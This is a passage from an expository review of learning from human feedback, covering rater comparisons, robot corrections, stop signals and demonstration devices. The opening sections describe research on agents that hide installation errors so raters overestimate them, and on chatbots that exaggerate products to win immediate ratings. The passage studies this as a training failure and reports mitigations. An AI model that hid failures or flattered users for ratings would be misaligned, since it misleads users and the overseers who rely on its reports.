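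Lang and colleagues give the example of an agent that installs software while a rater reads its log. Suppose a working installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error message −4, a failure with the message hidden −5, and no attempt 0. Installation succeeds half the time. An agent that leaves errors visible scores 1 on average, and the rater judges this correctly. An agent that hides errors scores only 0.5, but when its installation fails, the rater finds an empty log and has to guess whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. A rater who thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a hidden failure values the empty log at −1. Hiding errors then appears to score 2.5 on average, so training favours it. Training stops favouring it only if the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above 80 percent. When Lang and colleagues simulated their own version of this example, the agent's behaviour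 switched exactly where their theory predicted.

Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for cases where an agent looks better because the rater overestimates it more. In the opposite problem, overjustification, the agent gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. If the rater assumes the worst about a quiet log, the agent may fill it with details that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next. They prove that if the same events always look the same to the rater, any policy that training wrongly ranks above the truly best one must show at least one of these faults.

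Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate the result in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. A worse policy can rank first only if the evaluator's error favours it by at least as much as it falls short. In the installation example, hiding errors is worse by 0.5, but the rater overestimates it by 2. Li and colleagues train a second model to read the agent's full record and expose deception, and they add a check on its accusations. They report improvements with small language models and say that reliable oversight of increasingly capable agents is still an open problem.

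Designers could also try to account for what the rater can see, but this doesn't always work, even when they know exactly what the rater believes. A successful installation may look the same whether or not the agent switched off error messages. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, comparisons determine only their average value. An average of 6 fits a reward function that gives 6 to each case, or one that gives 2 to the installation with messages left on and 10 to the one with messages switched off. Designers can't tell which function is right by collecting more comparisons, and the second would encourage the agent to hide errors. Lang and colleagues tested four simulated settings in which ordinary training failed. Modelling the rater's view led to the best behaviour in three of them, though they attribute one of those successes to luck.

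*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes a simpler precaution for some of these cases, which is to limit the reward model's training inputs to what the rater saw. Otherwise the model may learn to associate the rater's approval with details the rater never knew about. Showing the rater more would address the cause more directly, where possible.

### Consequences that come after the rating

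Even a rater who sees everything the agent does can't see what happens later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with a shopping chatbot. The customer needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and relies on the chatbot to learn which products have it. If customers rate the conversation as soon as it ends, the chatbot can earn a high rating by making a product sound better than it is.

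Liang and colleagues trained one version of the chatbot on such immediate ratings. For the other version, they simulated the customer's decision and its outcome, and collected the rating only after the customer learned whether the product met the requirement. Exaggeration no longer helps in this version, because the simulated outcome does not depend on how the chatbot described the product. In both versions, a language model played the customer and gave the training ratings.

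The researchers then tested the two versions with 200 people. They measured actual benefit on a scale where buying an unsuitable product counts as −1, buying nothing as 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product as 1.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
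| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings do not show the difference. On average, people who used the first chatbot would have been better off buying nothing. Collecting more of these ratings would not have revealed this, because they showed no significant correlation with the benefit people received from that chatbot.

The outcome in this experiment was unusually easy to supply because the researchers had a table of each product's features. Advice about a career or a medical treatment may take years to prove right or wrong. A simulated outcome removes the chatbot's incentive to exaggerate, but an inaccurate simulation can still teach it to give bad advice.

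### Values and surface features

Even if raters see everything that matters, an agent may draw the wrong lesson from their choices. For example, a patient might always pick doctors who take time to explain the options, all of whom happen to practise family medicine. An assistant could conclude either that the patient wants clear explanations or that the patient wants family doctors. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a test of which lesson language models draw.

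The test first shows a model 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user. Each choice pairs a value, such as avoiding harm or correcting past mistakes, with a surface feature, such as whether an AI agent adapts to its user or always behaves the same way. In one case, the user always prefers an adaptive agent that avoids harm to an unchanging agent that corrects its mistakes. The test then swaps the features, and the model has to predict whether this user would choose an unchanging agent that avoids harm or an adaptive agent that corrects its mistakes. The generalisation rate is the share of predictions that follow the value, and chance would give 0.5.

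The average rate across nine models was 0.30, ranging from 0.23 to 0.40. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 0.25, and telling them to follow the deeper value raised it only to 0.33. The number of examples made almost no difference. The rate was 0.31 with the fewest examples and 0.30 with both 20 and 40.

More examples could not have settled the question, because the value and the surface feature predicted each of the user's choices equally well. The rate therefore measures what a model assumes when the evidence is ambiguous, and these models mostly assumed that the user cared about the surface feature. That isn't always a mistake, since some users do care more about how an agent behaves on the surface. People may make the same assumption, but the researchers' checks didn't test this. People predicted the user's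 choice correctly 91 percent of the time after being told which value the user held, and they were not given the harder task of inferring that value from examples.

The benchmark also tests what models infer from examples in a prompt, not what they learn from comparisons in training. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect match between value and feature is a worst case. The nine models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. But the design suggests a practical remedy, because the assistant would learn more from one choice between a brusque family doctor and a specialist who explains things well than from forty more choices of the original kind.

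### What a limited set of comparisons can achieve

Comparisons can also simply run out. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a paper from September 2026, calculate how much a model can improve with a given number of them. In their simplified setting, the values of possible answers vary independently around an average, with standard deviation *σ*. The improvement over the original model is at most

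*σ* √(2 · min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

Here *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given request. *K* limits how far training may move the model from its original behaviour. For example, picking the best of 8,192 sampled answers corresponds to a *K* of about 8.

The logarithm makes progress slow. If every answer is relevant and *K* is large enough not to matter, a thousand comparisons allow an improvement of at most 3.9 standard deviations. A million allow at most 5.4, which is 38 percent more from a thousand times as many comparisons. A developer who raises *K* well beyond the logarithm gains nothing and risks training the model to exploit errors in the reward model.

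Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on 600 to 300,000 comparisons made by a large reward model instead of human raters. For the smallest model they trained on these comparisons, the square root of the logarithm explained 99 percent of the variation in the best improvement achieved, while a straight line explained 57 percent. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the experiment is better evidence for sharply diminishing returns than for the exact curve.

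This limit comes from too little information. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and the number of random draws limits how good the best one is likely to be. The proof relies on that count, so the same limit would apply if raters gave every answer an exact score. Comparisons can come within a constant factor of the limit, even when raters make random errors. Knowing the order of the answers is enough here because the model only has to find a good answer to each request and never has to trade one request off against another.

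For that kind of task, comparisons have advantages. Zhao and colleagues credit them with being cheap, easy to collect in large numbers, and able to reward subtle improvements in quality. In Whitfill and Slocum's chatbot test, training on plain comparisons did better than training on amounts when two answers differed only in style. Raters also need very little skill to make comparisons. The owner of the coffee cup may be unable to steer the arm smoothly with a joystick, or to say what makes one movement smoother than another, but still recognise the smoother one at once. The person who taught a simulated robot to do a backflip never had to perform one or write down what a good one looks like.

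## What corrections and stop signals convey

A rater who compares two clips judges behaviour that is already over. A correction comes while the agent is acting or just after, so it identifies a particular moment and usually a better alternative. But when an owner pushes a robot arm away from a laptop, the arm's sensors register only a force at one instant. To learn from the push, the robot has to infer the whole path the owner would have preferred, and then why they preferred it.

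### From one push to a path

Jeon and colleagues match each push the person could have given with a path. It is the path closest to the original that keeps the same start and end but passes through the point to which the person moved the arm. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, use a similar rule:

*q* = *p* + *μ* *A*⁻¹ *U*

Here *p* is the planned path, a list of the arm's positions at successive moments, and *q* is the path the person seems to want. *U* contains the force at the moment of the push and zeros at every other moment. Multiplying by *A*⁻¹ spreads the push over neighbouring moments, and *μ* sets the size of the change.

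Suppose the robot's plan has five positions in a straight line over the laptop, and the owner's push moves the third one 10 centimetres sideways. If the ends stay fixed and the robot minimises the differences between neighbouring shifts, the positions shift by 0, 5, 10, 5 and 0 centimetres. Bajcsy and colleagues base *A* on acceleration instead, which gives a smoother curve.

The designers chose the shape of this detour. An owner who wanted the arm to move aside briefly could give exactly the same push as one who wanted it to swing wide from the start.

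### From a path to a change in weights

The robot then compares the two paths on each feature it measures, and shifts its reward weights toward the path the person seems to want:

new weights = old weights + *α* (features of *q* − features of *p*)

The number *α* sets how much the robot learns from one push. Suppose *α* is 2, and the robot adds up each of two features over the five positions: sideways distance from the middle of the laptop and height above the table, both in metres. At first, the robot has no preference about the laptop but prefers to keep the cup low. The owner's push is mostly sideways, but it also lifts the arm by 1, 2 and 1 centimetres at the three middle positions.

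| Feature | Planned path | After the push | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from laptop | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Height above table | 1.00 | 1.04 | −1 | −0.92 |

The robot now plans the rest of its movement with the new weights, so it keeps its distance from the laptop after the owner lets go. It is also slightly more likely to carry the cup high, which the owner did not intend.

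Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people and a seven-joint arm that carried a cup incorrectly by tilting it, holding it too high, or passing over a laptop. The same people also corrected an arm that gave way when pushed but then returned to its original path. They pushed the learning arm significantly less and for less time, and it performed the tasks better. They rated how well it understood them at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the other arm, but did not find it more predictable. *Physical Interaction as Communication* reports that learning from pushes took fewer corrections than reshaping the path after each push without learning a preference.

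Bajcsy's test favoured the method because the robot considered only two features in each task, speed and the one people had to correct. With more features, accidental changes like the one in height become harder to avoid. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes an earlier remedy, which is to update only the weight of the feature that changed most. In the example, the robot would raise the weight on the laptop feature to 0.40 and leave the weight on height at −1.

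### When the robot cannot represent the reason

That remedy fails if the robot doesn't measure what the owner cares about. Suppose the cup is tilting, and the owner twists the robot's wrist to level it but also pushes its hand down a little. If the robot measures height but not tilt, it detects only the change in height and infers that the owner wants the cup closer to the table. The cup keeps tilting, so the owner corrects it again, and the robot learns the wrong preference more strongly.

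Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, give the robot a way to notice this. They assume that people don't waste effort. If the owner wanted only to lower the cup, they would push straight down. The robot therefore compares the actual push, *u*, with the weakest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, *u*\*:

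confidence = *k* / [2*λ* (|*u*|² − |*u*\*|²)]

Here *k* is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and *λ* is how much they mind the effort. Suppose the owner pushes with 4 newtons of force downward and 3 sideways, for a total of 5. A push of 4 newtons straight down would have lowered the cup just as much, so the difference between the squares of the two forces is 25 − 16, or 9. If the sideways part had been only 0.9 newtons, the difference would have been 0.81 and the robot's confidence would have been eleven times as high. When its confidence is low, the robot makes a smaller update or none.

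Twelve people then corrected a real robot arm in four tasks, two in which the robot had the relevant feature and two in which it didn't. When the feature was missing, the arm's final behaviour was significantly closer to the desired behaviour if it estimated its confidence than if it trusted every push. When the feature was present, the two methods did about equally well. Estimating confidence therefore reduced the harm from misunderstood pushes without making the robot noticeably worse at learning from the others, but it did not teach the robot what people had wanted when it misunderstood them.

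The check can also miss the problem. In a related test with demonstrations, twelve people guided the arm while keeping a cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for. Some of their paths also happened to avoid a laptop, and the robot became confident that they were avoiding the laptop. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often in robots with richer sets of features, because some wrong explanation will usually fit. The method also can't distinguish a missing feature from a person who doesn't behave as the model of human choice assumes.

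### Teaching the missing feature

A robot that detects a push it can't explain can ask for help. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), it asks the person to move its arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, the person starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it outward in several directions. The robot assumes that the feature falls steadily along each movement. A recording with eleven positions therefore provides 55 ordered pairs, though these are far from 55 independent answers. After learning the feature, the robot uses the original push to update its weights.

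This works only if the person knows what the robot is missing and can show it by moving the arm. Dragging the arm away from a laptop may also move it away from the table's edge, lengthen its path and change its posture. Ngui and colleagues simulated a harder case, with a cup next to the laptop. Corrections to the robot's movement never revealed which object mattered, so every model they tested learned to avoid the area where both had stood.

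They then kept the robot's movement the same and moved the laptop instead. One of their models learned the intended preference because only the laptop had changed. Two others learned to avoid too wide an area, and an older method could not connect the preference with the laptop. The researchers generated the corrections themselves, so it is unclear whether ordinary users would think to move the laptop. But the result shows why more pushes would not have helped. As long as the cup and laptop stay together, moving the arm away from one also moves it away from the other.

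Words can separate them at once and also give the reason. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) gives the example "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" From this sentence, a language model adds the laptop to the robot's features, widens that feature to cover all electronics, and removes an irrelevant one about a bowl. The wider feature would also protect the phone on the cup owner's desk.

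The researchers compared the full system with one that could only add features, scoring behaviour from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). In simple navigation tasks, both systems scored 1.00 when the robot only needed a new feature. When the robot had to widen an existing feature, the full system scored 0.91 and the other scored 0.59. Twelve people also typed corrections to a simulated arm, and they rated the full system significantly higher than either of two simpler systems at understanding what they meant.

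The widening depends on the language model's common sense, so the researchers expect it to fail for unusual personal preferences. For example, an owner who protects the laptop only because it is borrowed may not care about the phone. The system also uses language only to decide which features matter. If the owner says "stay even further away from the laptop", it ignores "even further" and has to learn that feature's weight from demonstrations.

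### Late pushes and silence

People take time to notice a fault and reach for the robot's arm. If the arm moves at 30 centimetres per second and the owner takes half a second to react, the push comes 15 centimetres past the point where the fault occurred. Spreading the push over neighbouring moments reduces the error, but the detour is still centred in the wrong place.

A push is also a poor way to correct timing. The formula for the preferred path changes where the arm is at each moment, but not its schedule. Bajcsy and colleagues say timing preferences would need a different approach. In experiments by Bobu and Bajcsy's team, every path had to take the same total time, so the arm moved faster on longer paths. An owner who tried to make such an arm more careful by pushing it into a wide detour around a colleague would have sped it up. The arm also ignored further pushes until it finished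 processing the current one.

Silence is harder to interpret. The owner may approve of the path, may be looking elsewhere, or may dislike the path but not enough to get up. The last possibility follows from the model Bajcsy and colleagues use, in which people weigh how much a push would improve the path against the effort of pushing.

Suppose the robot thinks its path has a 50 percent chance of being good. The owner watches 80 percent of the time and, when watching, finds a bad path worth correcting 70 percent of the time. The owner therefore pushes the robot on 56 percent of bad paths and doesn't on the other 44 percent. If the owner never pushes it on a good path, a run without a push raises the chance that the path is good to 69 percent. A robot that assumed the owner would correct every bad path would be certain its path was good after one such run.

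Ten silent runs would justify near certainty if the owner's reasons for silence varied independently. But if the owner never looks at that end of the desk, the tenth silent run adds no information beyond the first. The update rule of Bajcsy and colleagues avoids false confidence by learning nothing from silence. Without a push, the planned and preferred paths are the same, so the weights don't change. As a result, the robot also learns nothing from an owner who watched closely and was satisfied.

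### What a stop leaves open

Pressing a stop button takes less skill than pushing the arm, but it conveys less. It shows only that the person preferred halting to letting the agent continue. Suppose the arm would pass the laptop and a colleague before reaching the coaster. Reaching the coaster is worth 5 points, and standing still is worth 0. If the owner presses stop and makes no mistakes, the penalties for passing the laptop and the colleague must total more than 5 points. The stop doesn't show how that total is divided between them, and either one could account for all of it.

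Even a thousand stops on the same route would not answer this question. A stop on a route that passes only the laptop would partly answer it, because the penalty for passing the laptop must then be more than 5. In either case, the robot would not learn which route the owner would have accepted.

Larian and colleagues prove more generally that a stop reveals information about the reward only for features that occur along the halted path. Because of this limit, their teaching algorithm needed more layouts with emergency stops than with demonstrations to convey everything that each type of feedback could reveal. In the lava environment, it used an average of 12 different layouts with emergency stops and 5.5 with demonstrations.

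The decision to stop the robot instead of pushing it may also be informative. Jeon and colleagues suggest that if a person could have done either, the robot can infer that stopping suited the situation better. If a small sideways push would have solved the problem, the owner would probably have given one. But this inference needs a good estimate of how much effort each option takes the person. An owner sitting across the room with the stop button in hand might press it for a fault that a light push would have fixed.

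### Taking over from a learner

Many robots learn a policy directly from a person's actions without inferring a reward. If they learn only from recordings of good performance, small mistakes can build up. Suppose a robot has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake at each of 100 steps. If it recovers immediately each time, it makes one wrong move on average. If its first mistake takes it somewhere the recordings never covered, and every later move is wrong, the average rises to about 37.

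Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner acts, and an expert labels each situation that comes up with the action they would have taken. The learner trains on the old and new examples together and then acts again. The expert's labels now cover situations that the learner reaches by mistake, including ones an expert would never have got into.

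This works better when the expert is a computer program than when it is a person. Someone labelling a self-driving car's steering turns a wheel that does not control the car. People normally steer by turning a little, watching what happens and adjusting. Without that feedback, they can't tell whether they have turned too far or too late. Rakita's participants had similar difficulty with a delayed robot, but here the feedback never comes. More labels of this kind would reproduce the same distortions.

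Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2019) changed the interface with human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger). The person watches the learner drive, takes full control when it seems to be heading for trouble, steers back to safety and hands control back. The learner trains on what the person did while in control, so the labels come from ordinary driving. The method also uses the moments when the person takes over to estimate how uncertain the learner can be before it becomes unsafe.

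The new interface loses different information. Periods without intervention have no labels, so it is again unclear what the person's silence means. Because people take over late, the recordings are better for learning how to recover from trouble than how to avoid it.

Later systems combine takeovers with the robot's own trial and error. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Luo, Xu and colleagues had people take over while real robots practised tasks such as assembling parts. The robots reached near-perfect success after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as robots trained by imitation and worked 1.8 times as fast.

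The robotics company Physical Intelligence reported in November 2025 that a similar combination more than doubled the rate at which its robots completed some of their hardest tasks, and roughly halved their failures. These gains don't show how much the takeovers contributed, because the robots also learned from their own successes and failures. That practice can teach a robot to work faster than its overseer, which copying the overseer doesn't train it to do.

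### Edits to a draft

A user who edits an assistant's draft is also correcting its behaviour, but has time to read the draft and can change exactly the words that are wrong. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) studied an assistant that summarised documents and wrote emails. After each edit, a language model wrote a short description of the preference that seemed to explain it. For each new task, the assistant looked up the descriptions from similar tasks and followed them. Its drafts needed less editing than those of the other methods tested.

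Another language model simulated the users in this test and applied fixed preferences to every draft. Real users are less thorough. Someone who shortens the first paragraph of an email and sends the rest unchanged may have liked the rest or run out of time. The reason for the cut is also uncertain, because the user may want shorter emails in general or may not want this recipient to know something.

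### Faults that nobody gets to correct

Corrections work best for local faults in behaviour that is already nearly right. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) points out that people guide the robot through the whole task when they give a demonstration, but fix only a snippet when they give a correction. The owner can move the cup a few centimetres away from the laptop without showing the robot how to lift it or put it down.

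For the same reason, corrections convey overall aims poorly. Larian and colleagues show that even unlimited corrections or demonstrations leave more reward functions possible than unlimited comparisons do. In simulations by Metz and colleagues, the rewards that robots learned from corrections and demonstrations matched the true reward less closely than those learned from other kinds of feedback. But a close match did not reliably lead to good performance, and some agents performed well despite a poor match. A reward function can work well enough in the situations an agent usually encounters and still misrepresent what its overseer wants overall.

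Corrections also require someone to see the fault. If the arm carries the cup dangerously once in 1,000 trips, an owner who watches 100 trips has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing it happen. As the arm improves, the remaining faults become rarer and the owner has to watch longer to make each new correction.

A robot can look for some gaps in what it has learned without waiting for a fault. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that checks how much each feature varies across a person's demonstrations. Wide variation suggests that the person may have neglected the feature, so the robot explains what it is unsure about and asks for a demonstration to address it. The robot learned better this way than by asking random questions, but the method can only reveal gaps in features the robot already measures.

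## What demonstrations record besides intent

Besides what a person wants, a demonstration records whatever the input device did to their movements. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, put this in a formula:

(*s*, *a*) ∼ *φ*(*π*(*s*), *ρ*)

Here *π* is the person's own policy, which gives the action they want the robot to take in situation *s*. The device turns that action into something else, *φ*, which also depends on *ρ*, the response of the robot and its surroundings. The training data are the resulting pairs of situations and actions (*s*, *a*). Joystick-style controllers, for example, make it easy to move in straight lines, so the recording may contain two straight legs where the cup's owner wanted a smooth arc.

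A policy trained to imitate these pairs copies the device's contribution along with the person's. Collecting more demonstrations on the same device averages out random slips, but not distortions that the device introduces every time.

### The same task through different devices

Li and colleagues compared three ways to control a seven-joint robot arm. In the first, hand-guiding, the motors cancel the arm's weight and the demonstrator moves it directly. In the second, the robot's hand follows the movements of a handheld virtual-reality (VR) controller. In the third, the demonstrator uses a spacemouse, which has six axes, to set the speed and direction of the robot's hand.

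One person, who had never used any of the three devices, practised equally with each and then gave 100 demonstrations per device on each of three tasks: opening a drawer, turning a glass upside down, and pressing the pump of a sanitiser bottle. The researchers trained a separate policy for each device and task and tested it in 20 trials, half of them in situations unlike those in training. Hand-guiding gave the best policies for the drawer, by a large margin, and for the glass. It did less well on the pump, which takes force to press. Using one demonstrator removes differences between people, but the results may partly reflect which device suited that person.

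The hand-guided recordings of the drawer and the glass were more consistent, with similar actions in similar positions, while the teleoperated ones covered a wider range of positions. Both properties help a policy, so the researchers mixed a few hand-guided demonstrations with a larger number from the VR controller. On these two tasks, policies trained on the mixture did about 20 percent better on average than those trained on data from a single device. The gain was uneven, and for the glass, 100 mixed demonstrations led to 75 percent success compared with 70 percent for 100 hand-guided ones, a difference of one trial in 20.

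In a separate study, twelve people tried all three devices. They needed less practice with hand-guiding and found it less frustrating and less mentally demanding, but more tiring. Most preferred it for guiding a robot through a particular task, but most would choose teleoperation for large-scale data collection. Most existing robot datasets come from teleoperation, through devices that these participants found harder to control.

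Hand-guiding also puts the demonstrator's hands in front of the cameras. Li and colleagues had the robot replay each recording alone to get images without the hands, which takes extra time. In *Flash ALOHA*, Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead blacked out the areas around the hands, both in training and when the robot worked alone. This raised the success rate from 75 to 85 percent for inserting a battery and from 90 to 100 percent for folding shorts, but made no difference on two other tasks.

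*How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of demonstrating a task to a robot: guiding it by hand, using a joystick, and making hand gestures tracked by a sensor. Eight people gave 168 demonstrations. The researchers trained no policy and had the robot replay the recordings, nearly all at least three times, so the failures come from the demonstrations and the replay. The table gives the share of successful replays and the average length of a demonstration.

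| Task | Hand-guiding | Joystick | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a peg in a bowl | 88%, 17.4 s | 99%, 26.1 s | 93%, 38.2 s |
| Touch a point with a probe | 83%, 19.5 s | 80%, 39.2 s | 72%, 41.6 s |
| Wrap a cable | 58%, 24.0 s | 53%, 65.3 s | 49%, 74.8 s |

The joystick did best on the peg, which people could grasp from straight above with little wrist rotation. On the probe task, where the angle mattered, joystick paths broke up into segments and gesture paths wandered as people tried to adjust the tool. Few failures came from misunderstanding the task. Most were slipped grasps, poor alignment and similar faults, so the recordings only approximated what the participants wanted the robot to do.

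### Force

Hand-guiding failed on the sanitiser pump because it records where the arm went, not how hard the person pushed. Many robot controllers behave like a spring between the arm's actual position and its target:

force = *k* × (target position − actual position)

Suppose the owner guides the arm to press a lid onto the coffee cup with 10 newtons, and the spring constant *k* is 500 newtons per metre. The lid stops the arm, so the recording contains the position of the lid. On replay, the robot aims for that position, reaches it, and presses with no force. To press with 10 newtons, it would have to aim 2 centimetres below the lid, a position that isn't in the recording.

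Li and colleagues had no force sensor. When a replay failed, they ran it again with the targets shifted to correct for the first attempt's error. The robot then pressed the pump, but the recorded actions became jerky. Yao and colleagues warn that the same replay error can occur when a robot presses hard on something that barely moves, and they let operators replay recordings between demonstrations to catch it.

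Force readings from a demonstration can include the demonstrator's own push. *A System for Imitation Learning of Contact-Rich Bimanual Manipulation Policies* (Stepputtis, Bandari and colleagues, 2022) describes teaching two robot arms to fit a bracket onto four pegs. A person can demonstrate this by pushing the arms or the bracket, but pushing the bracket also puts force on the robots' hands, so a sensor there would register the push mixed with the resistance of the pegs. With a spacemouse, the person doesn't touch the robots or the bracket, so the readings come from the task alone. The researchers found spacemouse demonstrations harder to give, but the force readings proved crucial. They helped the robot estimate its progress, so it could detect when the bracket was caught on top of the pegs and adjust. It succeeded in 90 percent of attempts.

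Ordinary teleoperation has the opposite weakness. The commands can include a target below the surface, but the operator usually has to work by sight alone, like the surgeon in New York. In *DexDirect* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten people used a robot hand mounted on an arm to wipe a word off a whiteboard. When they dragged the arm by a handle, which let them feel the contact, 91 percent of attempts succeeded, compared with 56 percent when the arm followed a phone they moved through the air and zero when it followed their own arm through a camera. Tracking errors and delay probably account for part of this difference. The whiteboard results show that people could apply suitable force through the handle, but not that a robot can learn to do so from the recordings, because the researchers tested a trained policy only on moving a cube.

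### Pace

Pace is the clearest case of a robot learning a property of the interface as if it were part of the task. Vanc's participants took 24 seconds to wrap a cable by hand-guiding and 65 seconds with a joystick. A policy that imitates the joystick recordings will also take about 65 seconds, because the recordings don't show that the joystick caused the extra 41 seconds.

*DemoSpeedup* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports that even operators with over 100 hours of experience could not move a robot as fluently as their own hands. The paper attributes this to obstructed views, delay, the lack of touch, and the difference in shape between a human arm and a robot's. A policy trained at the operators' speed could not keep up with a moving production line.

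To measure this loss, Yao and colleagues compared their hand-guided system with puppeteering, in which the operator moves one arm and a second arm copies it. The table shows how often the trained policies succeeded and how long they took.

| Task | Puppeteering | Hand-guiding |
|---|---|---|
| Separate two stacked cups | 75%, 8.84 s | 90%, 3.97 s |
| Insert a battery | 55%, 17.87 s | 85%, 5.70 s |
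| Clear a table | 90%, 16.05 s | 100%, 6.81 s |
| Toss a ball and catch it | No demonstrations | 80%, 1.85 s |

Catching a moving ball by puppeteering was too hard for anyone to demonstrate the toss and catch that way, and more hours of trying would only have added failed catches. The other tasks compare two whole systems, with different arms and software. The hand-guided pace wasn't entirely natural, since the demonstrators worked against a timer, set to four seconds for the cups.

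Zhou, Hou and Baraka (2026), in *Static Is Not Enough*, found a similar limit in a much more common device, the spacemouse. They asked 25 people to flip an object in a pan with a robot arm. 31.2 percent of attempts succeeded with a VR controller, and none did with a spacemouse. A flip needs a sudden turn of the wrist, which the spacemouse smooths into steady motion. The devices did not differ significantly on two slower tasks, so a test with only those tasks would not have revealed the problem. Everyone used the VR controller first, which may have left them tired for the spacemouse but also gave them practice at the task.

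Playing slow behaviour back faster can make it fail more often. When Yao and colleagues ran the puppeteered battery policy at twice the rate, its success fell from 55 to 15 percent. Success fell to 30 percent when they skipped every second action instead. Some of the operators' slowness came from the device, but some of it was care that the task required, and a uniform speed-up removes both.

In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to separate a demonstration's path from its timing by learning from faster demonstrators. They train a model to predict how fast these demonstrators would move along each stretch of a path, given its shape, the instruction and usually the view from the robot's wrist. They then keep the path of a slow demonstration but change its timing, so that the time for each stretch is its length divided by the predicted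 speed.

They applied this to a large set of teleoperated demonstrations, using the pace of people who had moved a gripper by hand with no robot arm attached. At the median, the new timetable sped the arm up 1.57 times near grasps and releases and 1.28 times in between. If moving the coffee cup had taken 2 seconds around the grasp, 2 over open desk and 2 around the release, it would now take 1.3, 1.6 and 1.3 seconds. Most of the time saved would come from around the grasp and release, where teleoperators had slowed down most. In 120 simulated tasks, the resulting policy succeeded 60.8 percent of the time at 2.4 times the original speed. An ordinary policy that the researchers sped up to about the same speed succeeded 53 percent of the time.

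In a test on a real robot, a policy trained on demonstrations at their recorded pace took 6.02 seconds to stack three cups into a pyramid, and one trained on retimed demonstrations took 3.50 seconds. Each succeeded in 29 of 30 trials. People recorded the demonstrations by holding a gripper rather than teleoperating a robot, and the faster pace came from the quickest quarter of those recordings. The result therefore shows that policies inherit the pace of individual demonstrators, while the evidence about teleoperation comes mainly from the simulated tasks.

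A policy trained on just that quickest quarter succeeded in only 9 of 30 trials, and took 7.14 seconds when it did. The quarter contained 98 of the 412 recordings, which may have been too few to learn the task. The other recordings had useful information about where to move, even though their timing was worse.

The right pace also depends on the task. *EgoSpeedUp* (Oh, Domae and Yagi, 2026) adjusted the pace of each phase of robot demonstrations given with a 3D mouse, such as the approach or the grasp, using videos of people doing the same task with their own hands. When the robot straightened a rope, where a quick swing helps, its average time fell from 14.76 to 5.60 seconds and its success rate rose from 60 to 80 percent. When it carried a small tower of blocks, its average time fell only from 14.48 to 12.89 seconds, but its success rate rose from 55 to 85 percent. Speeding up every phase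 of the block demonstrations fourfold cut the success rate to 25 percent.

Even here, the robot's target was roughly half the human pace, because the method compares numbers of video frames and the researchers filmed people at about twice the robot's frame rate. The videos were most useful for showing which phases could go faster than others.

All of these methods treat extra slowness as a flaw in the demonstration. This is reasonable for stacking cups but can be wrong for the coffee. In Moon's timetable, a pause in the recording takes up no time. If the owner stopped the cup so a colleague could withdraw a hand, that wait would probably be removed along with the hesitations, unless the faster demonstrators had also slowed down at such moments.

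### Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from limits

Suppose a recording shows the owner steering the cup very slowly past the laptop. There are at least three ordinary explanations:

- Preference: the owner wants the cup to move slowly there.
- Mistaken belief: the owner would like it to go faster but thinks the arm needs a long distance to stop.
- Clumsy control: the owner knows how the arm behaves but can't steer it accurately at speed.

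The robot should copy the slowness only in the first case. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that observation can't settle questions like this without further assumptions. Their argument has three premises:

1. The agent learns about the person only from behaviour. To make its task as easy as possible, they grant it perfect knowledge of what the person would do in every situation.
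2. Behaviour depends on both the person's reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's skills, mistakes and biases. An explanation fits the observed policy *π* if *p*(*R*) = *π*.
3. The agent assumes nothing in advance about the planner.

Every possible reward function therefore fits the behaviour. For any *R*, a planner that produces *π* regardless of what the person wants, combined with *R*, explains the behaviour perfectly. The proof takes one line, and most of the paper deals with the natural objection that an agent should prefer simple explanations.

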